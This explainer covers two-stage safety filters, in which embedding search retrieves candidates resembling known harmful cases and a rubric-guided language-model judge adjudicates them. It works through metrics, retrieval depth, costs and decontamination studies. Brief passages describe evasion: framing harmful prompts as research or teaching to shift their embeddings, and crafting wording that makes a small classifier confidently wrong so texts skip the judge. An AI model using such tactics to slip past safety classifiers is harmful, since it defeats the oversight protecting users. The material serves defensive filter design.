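# Using a Language Model with a Fixed Rubric to Judge Similarity-Retrieved Candidates in Safety Classification

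## How a two-stage safety filter works

A two-stage safety filter separates harmful texts from harmless ones using a fast search and a language model, which requires much more computation. The search compares texts by meaning and selects those that most resemble a stored collection of known cases, the *reference set*. The language model, called the *judge*, then reads each selected text, or *candidate*, together with fixed written instructions, the *rubric*, and returns a verdict. Similar filters screen messages to chatbots, and researchers use them to find unwanted material in training data.

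Suppose the reference set includes a request for help poisoning a neighbour with a garden pesticide, and the filter checks a farming college's guide to storing pesticides safely. The search will rank the guide as a close match because the two texts share a topic and most of their vocabulary, including product names, toxic doses and the effects of swallowing the pesticide. The search doesn't measure the difference between aiding a murder and preventing an accident, so the judge has to identify it from the texts' purpose and content. Most of the difficulty in this task comes from *near misses*, which are harmless texts like this guide that closely resemble harmful ones in topic or wording.

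### What similarity can and cannot find

The search works on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the poisoning request gets (3, 4), the storage guide (4, 3) and a bread recipe (4, −3). *Cosine similarity*, the usual closeness score, multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

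cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the request and the guide, this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, which two embeddings reach when they point the same way. For the request and the recipe, it gives (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Some systems rescale the score. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guard for chatbots and software agents, maps it onto a range from 0 to 1, which would turn the recipe's 0 into 0.5. A threshold copied from one system can therefore be meaningless in another.

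A *top-k* search returns the k stored items most similar to a given text. With k = 10 and a library of 5,000 cases, it returns ten cases even when none of the 5,000 is related to the text.

Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) argue in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* that cosine similarity captures only topical relatedness and loses the word-level evidence needed to answer many yes/no questions. In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example of finding customer reviews that mention a billing issue. A review can describe a billing problem without using the phrase "billing issue", or use the phrase without reporting a problem. They conclude that neither keyword matching nor embedding similarity can make such judgements reliably.

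The problem is worse when two texts share a topic but have opposite meanings. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats arguments that take opposite stances on the same claim as the hard cases, because the right and wrong answers share so many words. *CoDeR* (2026) makes a similar point about negation and exclusion. Safety material is full of negation. For example, "never mix these two cleaners" and "mix these two cleaners" differ by one word.

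Embedding-based filters can also miss harmful prompts. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which classifies prompts from their embeddings, describes attacks that present a harmful request as part of a research or teaching scenario. This moves the prompt's embedding into a region between the harmful and harmless clusters, where a threshold is least reliable. Its remedy is to classify confident cases immediately and send those near the threshold to a person or a slower language-model judge.

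A judge can apply a distinction that the search cannot express. One classifier prompt in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) instructs the model to separate a prompt *about* a sensitive topic, which is usually safe, from a prompt that promotes or enables it, which is harmful. The storage guide and the poisoning request differ in this way. A judge may still apply the distinction incorrectly, so later measurements are needed to establish how often it is right.

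### Why not send everything to the judge?

A safety filter uses two stages mostly because running a large model on every document would take too much computation. Kim and colleagues note that asking a large model one yes/no question about each of 10,000 documents already takes thousands of seconds, and that the time grows in proportion to the number and length of the documents. A training corpus can hold many millions of documents.

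OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a written policy and a text and reason about how the policy applies to the text. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and in some launches safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total compute. For domains such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the content that belongs to the domain, and only that content goes to the reasoning model.

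OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that two-stage filters are still in use. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a safety reasoner determines where the model's response falls in a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks high-risk responses. The first stage is a trained classifier rather than an embedding search, but it has the same role of detecting the topic with little compute, so that the second stage can spend more compute examining the content.

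A third option is to train a dedicated classifier and skip the judge. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy. Such a classifier learns the policy only from the labels, so a policy change means retraining it, whereas with a judge the builder edits the rubric. That flexibility strengthens the case for a judge when harms are new or examples are scarce, but the case is much weaker when a team has plenty of labels and a settled policy.

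### The basic measures

An example with 1,000 texts, 20 of them harmful, can illustrate all the definitions. The search passes 100 candidates to the judge, including 18 of the harmful texts. The judge flags 30 candidates, 16 of which are harmful.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all texts that are truly harmful | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Recall | Share of truly harmful texts that the filter catches | 16 / 20 = 80% |
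| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are truly harmful | 16 / 30 = 53% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless texts that the filter wrongly flags | 14 / 980 = 1.4% |

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, as both concern false alarms. Here the filter wrongly flags only about one in seventy harmless texts, but almost half its flags are wrong because harmless texts outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. Precision falls further when harmful texts are even rarer.

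A false positive rate also depends on which harmless texts are counted. The judge in this example received only the 82 harmless texts that looked suspicious enough for the search to pass on, and it wrongly flagged 14 of them. Its own false positive rate is therefore 17 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the whole filter. Readers need to know which texts the testers used to interpret a published rate. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), for instance, reports a false positive rate of 4.80 percent for a guard named Arbiter on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Because these prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, 4.80 percent is a better result on them than it would be on everyday traffic.

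The judge evaluates only the texts that the search retrieves. The search missed two of the 20 harmful texts, so even a perfect judge could not have raised the filter's recall above 90 percent.

The last measure, *Cohen's kappa*, is for comparing two raters, typically a judge and a careful person. Raw agreement flatters everyone when one answer is very common. In the example, the filter's flags match the true labels on 982 of 1,000 texts, or 98.2 percent. A filter that flagged nothing would match on 98 percent. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label:

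kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.02 for "harmful" plus 0.97 × 0.98 for "harmless", or about 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.982 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or roughly 0.63. For the filter that flags nothing, kappa is exactly 0.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems with the human assessors of TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. One of the systems, UMBRELA, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Its kappa against the assessors ranged from 0.418 to 0.499 across five yearly test collections, well short of the 1 that would indicate perfect agreement. Researchers were calling UMBRELA state of the art, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer judges may well do better.

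### A design borrowed from search engines

The two-stage design comes from web search, where engineers call it "retrieve and rerank". *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) described an early and influential version with a language model in the second stage. For each query, BM25, a standard keyword-scoring formula, fetched about 1,000 passages. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then read the query with each passage separately and estimated the probability that the passage was relevant. The system sorted the passages by that probability.

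They tested it on MS MARCO, a dataset of real search queries, where on average only one of the 1,000 fetched passages was relevant. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each query. A query scores 1 if its first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and 0 if it is ranked lower. With the averages multiplied by 100, keyword search alone scored 16.5. The BERT reranker scored 35.8, 27 percent higher than the 28.1 of the best earlier system. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes retrieve-then-rerank as a prominent approach in large search systems. Language models in the second stage now score passages one at a time, compare them in pairs, or order a whole list in one prompt.

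The design has to change for safety, because a reranker only puts candidates in order. That is enough for web search, where the user wants the best ten results and it hardly matters whether the tenth is good in any absolute sense. A safety filter has to block, delete or allow each text, so it needs a verdict on each one against a standard. This task is called *adjudication*. If the ten nearest matches to the poisoning request are all storage guides, a reranker will still place one of them first, but an adjudicator should reject all ten candidates.

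Some researchers doubt that judging relevance and ranking by relevance are deeply different tasks. Meng and colleagues cite earlier arguments that the two are the same prediction in different formats, and they tested the idea by using eight rerankers as judges. Some rerankers already generate the word "true" or "false" before producing a score, so the researchers took that word as the verdict. They also tried a cut-off for all eight, counting any score at or above it as relevant. The converted rerankers beat UMBRELA in roughly 40 to 50 percent of comparisons. Rank1-7B, which writes out its reasoning first, matched UMBRELA's kappa of 0.450 on the 2020 collection and scored slightly higher on the 2022 one, 0.425 to 0.421. Older rerankers did much worse on the later collections, with most kappas under 0.3.

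So a good score with a cut-off can judge candidates reasonably well if the score measures the right thing. It did in those experiments, because the ranker and the judge were both predicting relevance. In a safety filter, the two tasks differ. The storage guide is highly relevant to a query about pesticide poisoning, so a reranker trained on relevance should give it a high score. No cut-off on that score will separate the guide from an equally relevant set of instructions for murder. The second stage must therefore apply a different criterion, which the builder writes in the rubric. Ordering is still useful, for example when human reviewers have time for only the fifty most worrying flags of the day.

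### The two layouts

Builders arrange the two stages in one of two ways, depending on which side of the comparison is fixed.

In a *corpus search*, each item in the reference set is a query used to search a large body of text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a related problem, finding test questions that leaked into training data in reworded form. A similarity threshold alone worked poorly, because a high threshold missed reworded copies and a low one flagged innocent text. On one history question, embedding similarity did not reliably separate a paraphrase from other questions in the same subject. Instead of using a threshold, the paper's tool retrieves the top-k training items for each test question and has a strong model such as GPT-4 label each pair "True" or "False", so a candidate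 here is a pair of texts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the same method but has the judge label only a sample of the matches, which is better suited to estimating how common contamination is than to removing every contaminated item.

The number of judge calls in this layout depends on the number of reference items and k. Five hundred reference items with k = 10 make 5,000 calls, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. Latency also matters little because no user is waiting for the result. An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that false positives can do fairly little harm too. It used a keyword blocklist as the first stage in removing hazardous biology from training data. In one version, documents with two or more blocked terms went to a trained classifier for review; in another, the filter removed them all without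 review. Models trained on the data from the second version knew the least about hazardous biology, and their scores on general knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point on average. A builder with a corpus that large may reasonably ask whether a second stage is worth adding.

In a *case lookup*, the filter takes a user's message to a chatbot as the query and searches a reference set for similar past cases or applicable rules before the chatbot answers. *Class-RAG* (2024) places the retrieved examples, some labelled safe and some unsafe, in the judge's prompt next to the user's text, and requires the first line of the reply to read "safe" or "unsafe". Choi and colleagues, who say they based their design on retrieve-and-rerank, split the work into more steps. Their search deliberately retrieves too many stored cases to improve recall. A language model then marks each case as applying,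 perhaps applying or not applying to the message, and the system discards those marked as not applying to improve precision. A further call then decides whether the message is safe. Because the system judges separately whether a case applies and whether the message is harmful, it can get either judgment wrong without the other.

Case lookup runs on every message while a person waits, so the compute it needs grows with traffic. A false positive means refusing someone with a legitimate question, such as a farming student who wants to know how to store pesticides, whereas a false positive when filtering training data only removes a document from the corpus.

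## Choosing what the judge will see

A filter catches a harmful text only if the search passes it on and the judge then flags it. The filter's recall is therefore a product:

overall recall = retrieval recall × judge's recall on retrieved items

Retrieval recall is the share of harmful texts that the search passes to the judge. In the earlier example, the search passed on 18 of 20 harmful texts and the judge flagged 16 of those 18, so the filter's overall recall was 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80. If the search instead finds 60 percent of harmful texts and the judge flags 95 percent of those, the filter catches 57 percent. A perfect judge would raise that to 60 percent, while raising retrieval recall to 80 percent would raise it to 76 percent.

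The judge's recall in this formula has to be measured on items that the search retrieved. Recall on a general test set can mislead, because retrieved items may be easier or harder to judge than the test items.

### Assembling the reference set

The search finds texts that resemble something in the reference set, so the set needs to cover the forms a harm can take as well as its topics. *Deep Ignorance* trained its classifier on labelled examples of hazardous biology that were nearly all drawn from scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in lecture transcripts, news stories or exam questions. It therefore used a language model to rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. It also kept every version of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognising papers it had already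 seen. A builder can vary a reference set in the same way, for instance by storing the pesticide request as a blunt question, a scene from a novel and a forum post.

The builder also needs harmless near misses. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* shows why. A language model extracted technical terms from hazardous papers, but many of these terms are common in ordinary biology. The researchers therefore compared each term's use in hazardous and general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in the hazardous ones. The final list had 6,178 terms. In an embedding search, the builder needs near misses to see how close harmless text comes to the reference set before choosing a cut-off. Some systems also store near misses as labelled entries for the judge to compare with the harmful ones.

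### What a single embedding can represent

Most embedding models compress a whole text into a single embedding, also called a vector, and this loses information that a safety filter may need. This information includes negation, as the two sentences about mixing cleaners suggested. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives a simple example in which most general-purpose models failed to place a headline much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

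There is also a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search that must be able to return any possible set of k documents out of n. Each set needs its own query vector, and the query vectors must lie some distance apart if relevant documents are to score clearly above the rest. Only so many vectors fit into a space at that spacing, so the number of dimensions d (the length of the list) must satisfy:

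d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, and γ is half the required gap in score between relevant and irrelevant documents. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 52 dimensions for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Real models need more. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

To see whether the limit matters in practice, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents each list things that a person likes, and its 1,000 queries ask who likes a given thing. Two documents answer each query, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of 46 of the documents. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the right documents in their top 100. On a smaller version with only those 46 documents, the best model placed fewer than 60 percent of the right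 documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt. So a judge may easily recognise a match that the search would never have passed to it.

LIMIT is an extreme case, because few real searches need every combination of documents. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) concludes that embedding-based retrieval doesn't need a high dimension to perform optimally. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* that the difficulty lies in encoding the query. They held the document embeddings fixed and calculated a vector for each query that ranked the right documents as high as possible. These vectors achieved at least 95 percent recall on nearly all of the 20 datasets, while models that had to produce a vector from the query's words rarely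 exceeded 50 percent.

Extra training did little to close this gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where relevant documents often share few keywords with the query, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters reached 98 percent recall on its training queries and 25 percent on new ones. Returning 100 documents per query helped, but recall still fell short of the maximum the document embeddings allowed. An embedding model fine-tuned on known harmful cases will therefore probably do very well on those cases, so a builder should test it on others.

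Two alternatives to a single vector keep more of the wording. One is a *multi-vector* model, which stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and matches the query's tokens against the document's one by one. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed ranking tasks for which single vectors must grow exponentially while multi-vector embeddings grow only polynomially. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues measured 99.8 percent recall on new queries for a fine-tuned multi-vector model and 6.8 percent for the fine-tuned single-vector model.

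Keyword search also comes close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms in the small version, keyword search's score fell by more than 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for one of the embedding models. Running both searches and passing on the combined results is a sensible default, since they fail on different texts. *SciRet* (2026), a study of search over scientific papers, recommends merging the two for the same reason. The combined list will contain more harmless candidates, but the judge can reject those, while it cannot recover a harmful one that the search missed.

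### The unit of text

Embedding models accept a limited length of text, and some cut off the excess without warning. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), a method for selecting training data, uses a model that does this after 2,048 tokens. A harmful passage on page 30 of a manual would therefore have no effect on the embedding.

The second stage can suffer from the same problem, and can make the ranking worse if it reads too little of each document. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) reports tests on long German documents, scored by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. On one set, keyword search alone scored 0.564. Adding Voyage Rerank 3, a commercial reranker, lowered the score to 0.430 when documents were trimmed to 1,024 tokens, but raised it to 0.663 when the limit was 8,192 tokens.

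The usual remedy is to divide long documents into chunks, score each one, and combine the scores. Busa-Fekete and colleagues take the average, which suits their purpose of judging whether a document is good training material overall. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, take the highest score for their embedding classifiers, and *Deep Ignorance* removes a document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. If one chunk of a 20-chunk manual scores 0.9 for harm and the other 19 score 0.05, the average is 0.09, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.9. The maximum is the better choice for safety, though it makes false alarms more likely for long documents.

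Small chunks have a drawback for the judge too. A paragraph of toxic doses from the pesticide storage guide looks much more harmful without the heading that explains its purpose. To avoid this, the builder can search with small chunks and then give the judge the matching chunk with the surrounding text.

### Top-k or a similarity threshold

A top-k cut-off fixes the number of judge calls in advance, but the number of true matches varies from text to text. If a harmful text circulates in 200 reworded copies and the search returns ten candidates, retrieval recall for that text cannot exceed 5 percent. If the corpus contains no copies, the judge still reviews ten candidates, and any match it reports is a false positive.

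A similarity threshold adapts to the number of matches, so it can pass on all 200 copies or none. However, the builder loses control of the workload, since a reference item on a popular topic may bring in thousands of candidates. A single threshold also suits some reference items better than others, because similarity only loosely predicts true matches. A short, generic item may be close to a lot of harmless text, while a long, specific one has few neighbours.

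Many builders will want both a fairly low similarity threshold and a cap of k candidates per search. When a search reaches the cap, it may have left out some matches, and the builder can retrieve more candidates for that item alone.

To choose k, the builder can record the rank at which the search returns each of a set of known matches. If 95 of 100 known matches appear in the top 20 and 97 in the top 50, raising k from 20 to 50 adds two percentage points of retrieval recall and requires two and a half times as many judge calls. The known matches must include some that people found without the search, because a set drawn entirely from its results would contain none of the matches it misses.

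### The price of depth

Retrieving more candidates (a larger k) can't lower recall, but research on rerankers suggests that giving the judge too many may worsen its results. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a small reranker called MiniLM did about as well as no reranking when given 10 candidates, and worse when given 100. *Public Profile Matters* (2026), which studies citation recommendation for scientific papers, found that performance on its larger datasets peaked at around 300 candidates and then fell. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the gains levelled off or reversed after 30 documents on one benchmark and 40 on another.

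These declines probably have different causes. The search-rubrics reranker reads its whole list in one prompt, and its developers suspect that the prompt became too long. *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025) also found that a reranker trained on lists of 50 passages held up better on long lists than one trained on lists of 20. Neither problem necessarily affects a judge that reads one candidate at a time. Performance also declines less with stronger models, and the best results in *BRIGHT+* came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is very weak by 2026 standards.

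Each extra candidate also adds another chance of a false match, even when the judge is accurate. Suppose that a filter compares a user's message with 20 stored cases and flags the message if the judge finds that any of them match. If the judge has a 2 percent chance of wrongly matching a harmless message in each comparison, and the errors are independent, the chance of no false match in all 20 comparisons is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 0.67. The filter would therefore flag about 33 percent of harmless messages.

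The table shows the trade-off for a judge that identifies 90 percent of the true matches it receives. The retrieval figures are invented, but they level off as retrieval depth increases, as real figures usually do.

| Candidates per text | Retrieval recall | Overall recall | Harmless texts flagged at 2% error per candidate | Harmless texts flagged at 0.1% error per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
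| 5 | 80% | 72% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 90% | 81% | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 93% | 84% | 64% | 5% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An alarming but harmless message may cause the judge to err in every comparison, which concentrates the errors on fewer messages. With 20 candidates and a 2 percent error rate per comparison, the share of harmless messages flagged can be anywhere from 2 percent, if all the errors fall on the same messages, to 40 percent, if no message has more than one error. Candidates further down the list also tend to be less similar to the message, so they may be easier for the judge to reject. The builder should measure the error rate per message rather than infer it from the rate per comparison.

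Holding false flags to 1 percent with 20 independent comparisons would require an error rate of about one in 2,000 per comparison. Requiring two matches before flagging is easier and reduces the 33 percent to about 6 percent, but it misses harmful messages that resemble only one stored case. A final call could instead judge the message as a whole, as in Choi and colleagues' system.

A builder might also place a small reranker between the search and the judge to shorten the list, but it needs testing on the builder's own texts. *SciRet* used scientific papers to test a reranker trained on ordinary web searches, and the share of relevant results in the top five fell from 60 percent to 40 percent.

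### Keyword lists and clusters

A keyword list can replace embedding search as the first stage. The list in *Deep Ignorance* requires no graphics processors. It cleared 91.6 percent of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training corpus because they contained fewer than two listed terms. In tests, the list caught 98 percent of hazardous documents. Its precision was 58 percent on one test set and 44 percent on another that included ordinary web pages.

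Those precision figures are a poor guide to precision on a real web crawl. More than a third of the documents in the second test set were hazardous, far more than anyone would expect on the web, which raises measured precision. But the set's web pages were all ones the list had already flagged, which lowers it. The recall figure also depends on the test material, which was largely scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. A keyword list works well for virology because it's hard to discuss the subject in depth without its vocabulary. It would do much worse on harassment or fraud, where the harmful texts use everyday words.

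Clustering can also reduce the number of judge calls. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) grouped similar ads, had a language model review one representative of each group, and applied its verdict to the rest. This cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and found twice as many violations as an earlier model that wasn't a language model. However, a wrong verdict on the representative is applied to the whole group, and even a correct one will be wrong for some ads if the group mixes harmful and harmless ones.

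*TBDFiltering* addresses mixed groups by arranging documents in a tree, with broad clusters at the top and narrower ones below. A language model scores a random sample from a cluster. The method keeps the whole cluster if nearly all of the sample is good and discards it if nearly all is bad. Otherwise, it repeats the process on the smaller clusters below. When the tree divides into K nearly uniform clusters, the number of model calls is at most 2K times the sample size, however many documents there are.

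The "nearly all good" standard is dangerous when harms are rare. If 1 percent of a large cluster is harmful, a random sample of 20 documents contains no harmful ones 82 percent of the time, and the method would keep the cluster even if the sample included one. Such methods are better suited to judging general quality, where a few mistakes in each cluster do little damage, than to finding a handful of dangerous documents.

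### Requiring agreement or accepting either verdict

A search followed by a judge flags a text only if both stages select it. The alternative is to run two detectors on every text and flag any text that either one selects. Consider 10,000 texts, of which 200 are harmful, and two detectors whose errors are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A alone | 90% | 10% | 16% |
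| Detector B alone | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Both must flag | 72% | 0.5% | 75% |
| Either may flag | 98% | 14.5% | 12% |

Requiring both detectors to flag a text raises precision, because a harmless text is flagged only if both are wrong about it. It lowers recall, because a harmful text is missed if either one fails to flag it. Accepting a flag from either detector has the opposite effects. It also removes the saving in compute, since the more compute-intensive detector has to run on every text.

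Maini and colleagues scored each document twice on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and kept the higher score to maximise recall. One score came from Qwen 2.5-7B, a fairly small language model prompted with a rubric for that scale, and the other came from a classifier they trained, based on an embedding model. Counting any score of 1 or more as unsafe, the embedding classifier had a recall of 77 percent, the language model 89 percent and the combination 95 percent.

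The correct answers in this test came from another model, GPT-4o-mini, so the figures measure agreement with it. Of the 2,548 documents that GPT-4o-mini scored as safe, the embedding classifier flagged 7 percent, the language model with the rubric flagged 24 percent, and the combination flagged 26 percent. Most of the false positives therefore came from the language model. Adding the embedding classifier to it raised recall by six points and the false positive rate by about two points.

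An experiment at Anthropic shows that adding a second stage may not help. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. On synthetic test documents, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they tried it as a second stage after the classifier.

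This combination did worse than the classifier alone. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on questions about such weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspected that real documents differed from the synthetic ones, and that the definition of harm was too subtle for a simple prompt. They chose the fine-tuned classifier by itself. Sonnet 3.5 is now old, and a current model with a better rubric might reverse the result, but a builder should still compare both stages together with the first alone on real text.

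### A cost calculation

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A judge with 70 billion parameters would therefore need about 2 × 70 billion × 500 billion, or 7 × 10²², operations to read a corpus of 500 billion tokens, the size of the main corpus in *Deep Ignorance*. Training that study's own model, with 6.9 billion parameters, took less than half as many, 3.14 × 10²².

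If the judge reads only the 8.4 percent of documents that the keyword list flags, and these are of average length, the work falls to 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. The earlier example of a corpus search used 5,000 judge calls. At an assumed 1,500 tokens per call, including the rubric, the judge reads 7.5 million tokens. A model must also embed the whole corpus before the search can run. The table assumes that this model has 137 million parameters, the size of the embedding classifier in *Safety Pretraining*.

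| Step | Operations | Share of the compute used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole corpus | 7.0 × 10²² | 223% |
| Judge reads what the keyword list flags | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 19% |
| Small model embeds the whole corpus | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.4% |
| Judge reads 5,000 retrieved candidates | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.003% |

Judging everything would take more than twice as much compute as training the model. In the corpus search, embedding takes about 130 times as much compute as judging the retrieved candidates, so the builder could use a much larger judge, a longer rubric or several calls per candidate without adding much to the total. The builder can also reuse the stored embeddings whenever the reference set changes. In *Deep Ignorance*, the entire filtering pipeline, including preparing training data for its small second-stage classifier, took 0.83 percent of the compute used for training.

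Operation counts are only a rough guide to time and money. In speed tests in *RenderRank* (2026), a reranker with 4 billion parameters was nearly seven times as large as one from the same family with 0.6 billion, but took only about three times as long to run.

### Letting an accuracy target choose the difficult cases

Top-k and threshold searches send the judge the texts that look most suspicious. A *cascade*, like the remedy in *Reflex-Guard*, sends the large model only the texts for which a smaller model's confidence is lowest. Kim and colleagues describe a cascade in which the user sets an accuracy target and the system calculates how many texts it needs to send to the large model.

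The system first tries clustering. The large model labels a sample from each cluster, and if enough of the labels match, the system gives the whole cluster the majority label. This works when the answer depends on the topic, such as whether a medical abstract is about patients under 18, but fails when texts on the same topic can have different answers, such as whether an abstract gives enough detail to assess a study's validity. Separating the pesticide guide from the poisoning request is a question of the second kind.

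If some clusters remain mixed after the large model has labelled about 7 percent of the documents, the system uses those labels to train a small model. The small model gives each document a probability p of a "yes", and its confidence is 2 × |p − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even guess and 1 for certainty. The large model then labels another 5 percent of the documents as a calibration sample, which shows how often the small model is wrong at each level of confidence. The system adds a safety margin to these error rates, mainly at confidence levels with few sampled documents, and chooses the confidence threshold that requires the fewest calls to the large model while keeping expected errors within the target.

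For example, a 90 percent target on 10,000 documents allows 1,000 errors. Suppose the small model labels 6,000 documents with high confidence and an estimated error rate of 3 percent, 2,500 with moderate confidence and a rate of 20 percent, and 1,500 with low confidence and a rate of 45 percent. Accepting its labels for the first two groups gives 180 + 500 = 680 expected errors. Accepting the rest would add 675 and exceed the limit, so those 1,500 documents go to the large model.

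In tests on three collections of about 10,000 documents, the method averaged 1,555 to 2,080 large-model calls per question, including calls for training and calibration. It met the 90 percent accuracy target on 19 of 20 questions in each collection. The researchers treated the answers of the large model, Llama-3.1-70B, as correct, so accuracy means agreement with that model.

An accuracy target works poorly for rare harms, because the filter that flagged nothing in the earlier example would easily meet a 90 percent target. Developers of safety classifiers should set a recall target instead and include enough harmful texts in the calibration sample to estimate recall. The method also assumes that the sample resembles the texts the filter will receive. Attackers who learn which wording makes the small model confidently wrong can break that assumption, and their texts will never reach the judge.

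## Searching a training corpus for matches to a reference set

Researchers have documented this kind of search most fully in work on finding test questions in training data. Developers compare language models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If the training data contains those questions, even in different words, the score overstates what the model can do. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a model Meta released in 2023, on reworded copies of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8 percent to 85.9 percent.

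In these searches, the judge decides whether two texts pose the same problem, not whether either is dangerous. Someone building a harm filter would follow the same procedure to find texts that resemble known harmful cases. Researchers have measured the judge's errors in these searches, but the error rates may not carry over to harm filtering.

### The LLM decontaminator

Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator finds the k training items most similar to each test question and prompts a strong model for a true-or-false verdict on each pair. The model receives one pair at a time, so the other candidates cannot influence its verdict.

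The researchers tested the tool on sets of 200 question pairs drawn from three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, sociology and US history). Half the pairs joined a question to a reworded copy, and half joined two questions at random. They compared the tool with two embedding models that used a similarity threshold of 0.5, and with a search for shared *10-grams*, or runs of ten consecutive words. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three subjects.

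| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0 | 0 |
| English embedding model | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Search plus judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

On English algebra and sociology, the English embedding model scored slightly higher than the judge. But each embedding model failed badly on at least one set, and the judge never did. No single threshold would have fixed the embedding models' failures, because questions in some subjects are closer together than in others. A threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

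The test's non-matches were random pairs, which are easy to reject. In real use, the judge reads the nearest neighbours the search finds, so these scores are weak evidence of how often it would produce false positives on near misses.

Later work at Cisco shows how much the judge can change the result on real data. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched several public training datasets for benchmark questions. In Tülu 3, a large collection of training conversations, similarity alone flagged all of HumanEval (164 programming problems) and 83 percent of GSM8K (school maths problems). After the judge's review, these figures fell to 46.3 percent and 4.4 percent. But in Open-Platypus, a dataset known to contain questions from the MATH benchmark, similarity flagged 99.8 percent of the benchmark and the judge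 still confirmed 91 percent.

Shared vocabulary explains many of the rejected pairs. One benchmark question asked what security problem could arise from comparing two strings with "==". The search matched it to a question about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript, with a similarity above 0.75. However, the Cisco figures were not checked against hand labels, and according to the report, the judge checked only a subset of the matches, so the figures don't show how many of the rejections were correct.

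In the same report, the search excluded pairs with a similarity above 0.95, on the assumption that exact matching had already caught them. In a dataset called Primus-Reasoning, exact matching found 33.4 percent of one cybersecurity benchmark, while the search and judge together found only 10.2 percent. A builder who sets an upper limit like this has to combine both sets of results, or the final list will omit the most obvious copies.

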